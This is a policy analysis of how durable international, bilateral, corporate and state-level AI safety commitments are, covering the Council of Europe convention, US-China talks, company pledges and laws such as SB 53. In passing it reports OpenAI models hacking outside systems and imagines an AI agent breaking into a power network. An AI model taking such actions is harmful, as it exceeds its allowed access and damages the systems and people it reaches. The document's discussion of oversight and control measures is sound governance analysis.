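No single country can stop the Council of Europe's convention on AI from taking effect, so a US exit would not block it as Trump's memorandum blocked the TPP. In other respects, the convention is the closest legal parallel to the TPP among AI agreements. American officials helped write it, and the Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. A president with different views took office before the United States had ratified it.

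The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and says all 46 members took part in drafting it, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries. China, India and Russia did not take part.

### What the convention requires

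The treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must protect privacy and equality, and hold someone responsible when an AI system does harm. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to complain and must get enough information to contest its decisions. Parties must also assess risks, require tests "where appropriate" before a system's first use, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights. Each party must set up independent oversight and report on its progress within two years of joining.

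A government can meet many of these duties with laws it already has. The convention only applies existing rights to AI, as Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute. The convention also contains no penalties. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, found only a vague compliance mechanism that relies on governments' own reports.

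The convention has large exemptions. Parties need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles directly, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States made no declaration when it signed.

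Very little of this concerns catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The convention does not mention frontier models, weapons or the loss of human control, and it does not limit what a company may train. A determined government could interpret it broadly enough to cover such risks. A pandemic started with an AI model, for instance, would deprive its victims of their right to life, and the convention requires governments to consider how severe and how likely a harm is. But a government that preferred to do nothing could cite the research exemption, which covers many models before release, and its freedom to choose its own measures for companies.

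The convention may matter more to frontier AI as a basis for further agreements. Its preamble allows for these on specific issues, and one could deal with the most capable models, though nobody has negotiated one yet.

### Why no country has a veto

The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The threshold does not depend on a country's economic size or number of AI companies, so San Marino's ratification counts as much as the United States'.

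No single signatory can block the convention by refusing to ratify it. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. It has 21 signatories, 15 of them members, so if one refused, 20 signatories would remain, including at least 14 members. The United States isn't a member, so its decision doesn't affect whether the requirement for three members is met.

The EU has already ratified the convention, so blocking it would require 13 of the 15 members that have signed, or 17 of the 20 signatories other than the EU, to refuse to ratify. Further signatures would make blocking it harder. A threshold weighted by computing power or investment in AI would probably have given the United States a veto, much as the TPP's GDP test did.

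The drawback is that the convention could take effect with hardly any of the countries that build frontier models. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have fewer than 600,000 people between them, could bring it into force together with the EU.

### Two years on, one ratification

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed these signatories:

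| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other countries (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | Signed as a single body | 15 May 2026 |

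Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026.

The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member countries, none of which has signed separately, so its ratification counts as only one of the five required. It doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU itself is not a member. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which would be 1 April 2027 if, for example, the last of the four arrived in December 2026.

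Most of the delay seems to come from ordinary domestic procedure. The EU took twenty months even though it already had its AI Act. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

Switzerland is further from ratifying because it wants to change its laws first. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify, and officials have been drafting rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. They don't plan to consult the public on the draft until spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial intelligence*.

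Britain signed the treaty on the first day but had still not ratified it by late October 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, asked ministers in February 2026 when they would ratify it, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records. He asked again in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

None of these governments appears to be waiting for the United States, though American policy may have slowed them indirectly. Hoxtell found that since the negotiations began, governments had become less interested in binding rules and more concerned with competitiveness and national security. He still thought it likely that enough of them would ratify. Two years is also not unusually long. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, though the CPTPP took less than ten months.

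### What an American withdrawal would change

The United States has not withdrawn its signature. The Dutch Treaty Database has columns for renunciation and termination, and both are blank for the United States. Its change log, whose latest entry in mid-October 2026 was Albania's signature, lists no American withdrawal either.

In a January 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from another part of the Council of Europe's work, the Venice Commission, which gives governments expert opinions on laws affecting the rule of law. The United States had been a full member, according to European Pravda's *US leaves Venice Commission and two international tribunals in The Hague* (2026).

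The AI convention was not on that list, but this is weak evidence that Trump supports it. According to the Federal Register, the review behind the memorandum covered treaties "to which the United States is a party". The United States has only signed the convention, which does not make it a party, so the administration may have had no reason to look at it.

A letter like the one that ended the American role in the TPP would have little legal effect. It would release the United States from a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the treaty would still need five ratifications to take effect, and the EU's would still count. A later president could change course fairly easily, because the convention stays open, with no deadline, for the countries that helped write it to join on the existing terms.

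Ratification would not have bound the United States for long either. Once the convention is in force, a party can leave by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General and waiting a little over three months, a shorter wait than under the TPP or the Paris Agreement. If a president gave notice on inauguration day, 20 January, the United States would be out on 1 May.

The practical harm from American absence is larger, but other countries already bear most of it. Hoxtell judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States would ratify under Trump, and warned that its absence could discourage others and leave the convention purely European. The convention would also go without American money, since parties from outside the Council of Europe must help pay for its meetings. A formal withdrawal might make Canada and Japan a little more hesitant, because they sided with the United States in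 the main dispute of the negotiations. But other countries have a reason to ratify early whatever the United States does, because the first parties will write the rules for monitoring compliance.

The United States cannot stop the convention from taking effect, but a hostile American government could do it more damage as a party than from outside, because ratifying would give it a veto over many later decisions. The parties must agree on their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect. Every party must accept an amendment for it to take effect. The parties must also agree unanimously to invite a country that did not help write the convention.

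### Did negotiators weaken the text to keep Washington in?

Critics complained that the negotiators gave up too much to get the United States to sign. The evidence for this is strongest on the treatment of private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover them by default, with an option for governments to exempt them. The United States insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, and Britain, Canada and Japan backed it. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people, most of them involved in the talks, concluded that the final text reflected "significant US influence".

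One practical reason for the American negotiators' position was that the administration had little power to make companies comply. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and Biden's executive order applied mainly to federal agencies. The compromise let the administration sign without openly exempting American companies from a human rights treaty.

Civil society groups argued that most of the risks come from the private sector and that leaving it out would "send a dangerous signal". Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the choice given to governments made the treaty not especially binding. This slightly overstates the problem, because even a government that rejects direct application must address the risks that private companies create, in a way that fits the convention's purpose. But the government decides what measures that requires, and nobody can penalise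 it if they are inadequate.

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security uses of AI, a stricter rule than the EU would accept. It wanted this partly so that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The EU refused because its member countries control their own security policy, had already insisted on a similar exemption for national security in the AI Act, and gave the Commission no authority to negotiate on the subject. The United States eventually accepted an exemption.

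Other weaknesses had broad support. Governments generally resisted detailed rules on research. Germany, France and several other EU countries preferred a looser treaty that more countries would join. They gave up little by this, because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Some EU countries also sided with the United States and Britain in keeping civil society groups out of the drafting sessions.

The charge is therefore fair about companies but mostly wrong about the rest. A stricter text probably would not have achieved much more, because the EU already regulates its companies, and Britain, Canada and Japan might have stayed out along with the United States. Like the TPP countries, the negotiators did make concessions to secure American participation that they may never get.

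Unlike the TPP countries, parties to the AI convention can undo the concession on companies without a new treaty. Each party can declare that it will apply the convention's principles to the private sector, as the EU has done. But the parties can remove the national security exemption only through an amendment that all of them accept, including the EU, which had insisted on the exemption.

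## How durable are the US and Chinese leaders' understandings on AI?

China took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention, and the United States may never ratify it. The two leading AI powers have instead made promises to each other through meetings between their presidents. Since 2024 they have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that each government should be able to warn the other about AI incidents. American officials say the presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. As far as anyone has announced, these are all political commitments, so either government could drop them without breaking a treaty.

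### From one meeting to a new dialogue

Fudan University traces the official talks to Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from the two governments first met for the talks on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that session as mostly "setting up the table", with no major agreement on substance.

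Biden and Xi went a little further themselves in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that could launch missiles on its own might act on a false alarm before anyone noticed the mistake. But the promise probably required little of either country, since neither is known to want to hand that decision to a machine. The presidents also announced no way for either country to check that the other was keeping the promise.

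Biden had about two months left in office at the time of the Lima consensus. Unofficial talks between the two countries later built on it and took up AI and nuclear weapons, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The official dialogue stayed frozen until 2026. Trump's return does not fully explain the freeze, because Biden remained president for eight months after the May 2024 session and no second session took place in that time.

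Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In July the governments had still not settled when or where to meet, who would attend or what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held an AI session in September, during trade talks in the United States.

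Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the clearest written commitments so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

The two texts differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls it AI. The difference in terms may be harmless, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to keep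 an incident quiet could argue that an ordinary model did not count as superintelligence.

The incident channel is the most practical of these promises. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

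### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

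These promises are quite different. A rule requiring human involvement in *any* military decision would bar both countries from using a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets might be acceptable under a rule covering only *major* actions, as long as a person ordered the operation. Bessent later repeated the narrower version, which both armed forces probably meet already.

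The Chinese account contains neither. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention an agreement on military AI. Xi had made a similar point about human control at the White House in September, so his words in Shenzhen do not confirm a new promise. China may have agreed and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a firmer commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

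Each government has also described plans that the other has not stressed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang's plan will be hard to reconcile with the US rejection of global AI governance.

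It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so American officials might count conversations there as the promised exchange. If the round was instead delayed, that would be similar to what happened in the summer, when talks that Bessent expected within weeks took about four months to arrange.

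The presidents are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. AsiaOne expected tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce to be the main unfinished business. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the summit.

### How each promise could end

The table shows what it would take to abandon each understanding. None has a published exit clause, so a government would not have to give notice.

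| Understanding | Who announced it | How a government could end it | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both | Change its own command system | Perhaps nobody abroad |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Both | Stop arranging or attending meetings | The other government, fairly soon |
| Channel for AI incidents (2026) | Both | Stop sending warnings or answering them | The other government, if it was waiting for a reply; perhaps nobody, if an incident went unreported |
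| Sharing of testing methods (2026) | United States | Share nothing, or nothing useful | The other government, gradually |
| Human involvement in major military decisions (2026) | United States | Change its military rules or systems | Perhaps nobody until a war |

China's foreign ministry also said in September that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum's legal force would depend on its text, which neither side has published.

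The promises that matter most in a war are also the hardest to check. Each government would know if the other missed a meeting, but no foreign inspector can see whether a person or an AI system approved a strike. The Biden-Xi understanding could therefore fail without either government announcing anything, which could not have happened with the TPP.

An arrangement between two countries can't go ahead unless both take part, so each is a pivotal party. After the United States left the TPP, the eleven remaining countries could still trade with one another, whereas China would have nobody at the other end if the United States stopped answering the incident channel. China could set up a similar channel with Britain or the European Union, but neither could warn it about an accident that only Washington knew of.

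A government can keep some promises on its own. The United States would probably keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons even if it suspected that China had not, because a false alarm would endanger Americans too. The dialogue and the incident channel need both governments to take part, but they are easy to restart, since Trump and Xi revived official talks in 2026 without a treaty, a vote in Congress or the consent of any other country.

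### China can change course too

Xi has led China since 2012, and no opposition party can win an election and undo his promises the way Trump undid his predecessor's commitment to the TPP. His personal backing also gives a commitment weight with the officials who must carry it out. But he can change policy without a contested vote, a public debate or a serious challenge in court.

China has broken off talks with the United States several times under Xi. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs and the return of illegal immigrants. Much of this resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' progress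 on drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, two areas in which China had suspended cooperation in 2022.

None of these reversals required a change of leader, and AI did not cause any of them. A dispute over Taiwan could easily interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

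Outsiders also see less of how China makes its decisions. In July a source told Quartz that the government would spend a month consulting internally to decide which ministries' officials should attend the AI talks. Foreign governments have little besides official statements to judge China's commitment by, and ABC News found that the Chinese summary of the September summit gave few details.

US reversals are probably more frequent than Chinese ones, but other countries can often predict them. Trump, for example, had attacked the TPP long before he withdrew the US from it. China's next change of leadership, however, has no known date. Xi is 73 and has no publicly named successor, and whoever follows him will inherit promises that Xi made in person.

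### Chips and trade

American policy can also change quickly between elections. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A day earlier, the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains.

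Chip controls strain the AI talks because the United States is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep Chinese developers behind. China complains that the controls constrain its companies, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A commentary on the Chinese site China Economic Net (2026) welcomed the AI dialogue as a regular platform but warned that technology and trade barriers would leave less room for cooperation. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was still unresolved after Shenzhen.

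Suspicion could also make the talks less useful. A government that explains how it tests a dangerous model may reveal what the model can do. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. An official who believes that has a reason to tell China as little as possible.

Bessent argued that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point about the narrowest promises. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept it for the rest of the Cold War, because each feared an accidental war more than it wanted to keep the other uninformed. The argument is weaker for exchanges on testing, because the same information can be used both to make AI safer and to compete.

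The United States may also have little to offer in exchange for closer cooperation. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building their own chips. Bessent had also expressed disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Bessent leads on the AI channel, while Lutnick's department issues the export rules, so one part of the administration can disrupt another's negotiations.

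Trade disputes unrelated to AI could also disrupt the AI dialogue, because officials held their September session on AI within the trade consultations. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI might lose the meetings where they talk.

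### Will the talks outlast the two presidents?

Some doubt that either government wants much from the other. Before the US congressional elections of November 2026, Asia Times quoted an analyst named Chen, who called Trump's approach a tactical move to help Republicans keep their majorities. Chen expected American efforts to contain China to become more obvious after the vote and said Washington would not compromise on technology access or export controls.

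The restrictions of 16 November came about two weeks after the elections, which fits that prediction. But they also followed spying allegations connected with Nvidia, so the timing does not prove that the administration had been waiting for the vote. Trump met Xi again after the elections, and Bessent presented the military understanding as a major achievement when it could no longer help Republicans win seats. Chen's view may explain why the United States gives up so little in these talks, but not why the talks continue.

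Trump's opinions are another reason for doubt. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi sounded more open to setting boundaries, though that may have been easier for him to say if he expected Trump to refuse.

The more hopeful experts focus instead on the channels for talks between the two governments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described renewed contact in May as a possible step towards more substantial agreements. After the September summit, Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who meet regularly can keep a channel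 working when their presidents lose interest, and may persuade a later president to keep it.

There is little sign of that independence so far. Bessent said in November that the relationship between the two presidents now defined relations between the countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the dialogue would be more likely to outlast it if officials had by then exchanged a few real warnings and found them useful.

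Abiri suggested in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Outsiders could check an agreement on that more easily than a promise about military command, because companies release their models in public. But it would require the US government to place obligations on American companies, which Trump has been reluctant to do.

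## Do company pledges and domestic laws last longer?

AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models and hold back dangerous ones, and these promises do not lapse when a president leaves office. But executives can reverse them as easily as a president can drop a political commitment, and some have. US state and European laws have lasted better so far, although the state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do.

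### What companies promised at Seoul and New Delhi

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policies, reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages severe risks, by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

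No government promised anything so strict at Bletchley or Seoul. The companies that signed included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese frontier company among them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies' approaches "may evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly.

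The pledges companies made in New Delhi in February 2026 were much milder. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing across languages and cultures, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). The usage data are due by the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in 2027, so it is too early to judge compliance.

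Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that delegates had talked in the corridors about dangers such as loss of control but left them out of the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A company could keep both New Delhi promises and still release a model that helped someone build a weapon.

### How well companies kept their word

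The week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their Seoul promise by the deadline.

Twelve companies eventually published frameworks, ten of them original signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for risks not yet identified, and all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

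The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would still score only 54 percent. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

Changes between versions of a company's framework are better evidence of how durable its pledges are. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. In its August version, xAI dropped the promise of outside tests and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind's revised framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. If every developer measures its risks against the others', one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to lower theirs. Stelling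 and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's or Google DeepMind's changes.

An older set of pledges has formally lasted longer. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these commitments survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. But the Biden administration had created no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent.

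The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some may do more than they disclose, since companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. But a promise may survive for years simply because outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

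Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that would keep "risks below acceptable levels". Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

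On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, now appear only among the recommendations. The company also began publishing a list of safety goals and promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

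Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments give a similar reason for wanting international agreements. Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

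The promise was never quite as firm as it sounded, because a footnote in an earlier version of the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

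Critics thought the old promise was useful even if Anthropic might never have paused. Williams and Freund argued that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They expected a report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release to attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and thought that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. They still preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

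In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web (2026).

The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul, where the companies agreed to hold back a model they could not make safe enough, whatever their competitors did. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve, and that the company explained its reasons at length. No court or international body has the power to decide which reading is right.

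The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but a foreign government can't rely much on a promise that the company may rewrite every month or two.

### The proposed slowdown and the antitrust suit

If no company will pause alone, several might agree to slow down together. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies publicly supported something like this. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described their statements as new commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for the idea in an essay on "pacing the frontier".

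Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that pacing would mean moving money, staff and computing power away from making models more capable. The companies would instead use them to make models follow instructions and to understand the models' reasoning. Amodei also asked the US government to waive antitrust rules so that the companies could work together on safety.

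Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

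Public statements alone would probably not win the case, because American courts usually want evidence that rivals agreed on something. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reportedly been holding talks on safety, and the subscribers' lawyers could look there for evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

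Even a weak lawsuit may discourage companies from writing precise promises to one another. Vague pledges are safer in court but much easier to abandon.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control:

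1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company ensures that its models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

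The auditing layers would fill existing gaps. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia zero for internal audit, and found that only two of the twelve companies they assessed, OpenAI and Naver, described a strong board committee on risk.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a fair description because it does not legally bind the companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. He also compared the document to "a constitution", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

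Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies, objected to the accord's verbs. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, wording that nobody can prove they have broken. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Martin thought Trump's signature might signal that federal antitrust officials would tolerate such meetings. But the signature would not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing.

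The accord allows for later laws or regulations, and Amodei called it only "a start". There was already reason to doubt self-policing. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What the laws require

A company cannot rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own policy. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and the text of the EU AI Act.

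| Law | What the largest frontier developers must do | From when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
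| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, secure models against theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as such a violation. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine a company much more, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to the leaked filing that Martin cites, so its maximum EU fine would be about $138 million.

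SB 53 lets California enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but companies still write them. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It did not stop the company because it requires developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework but does not forbid weakening the framework. Anthropic had also published a separate framework to meet its legal duties, as Williams and Freund mention, so its better-known policy may not be the document California enforces.

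The EU gives companies less discretion. A developer can show that it complies with EU law by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

### What it would take to undo them

A state can repeal one of these laws only if a majority in both houses of its legislature votes to do so and the governor agrees or the legislature overrides a veto. A new president has no part in this. The greater danger to these state laws is pre-emption, in which Congress passes a federal law that overrides them.

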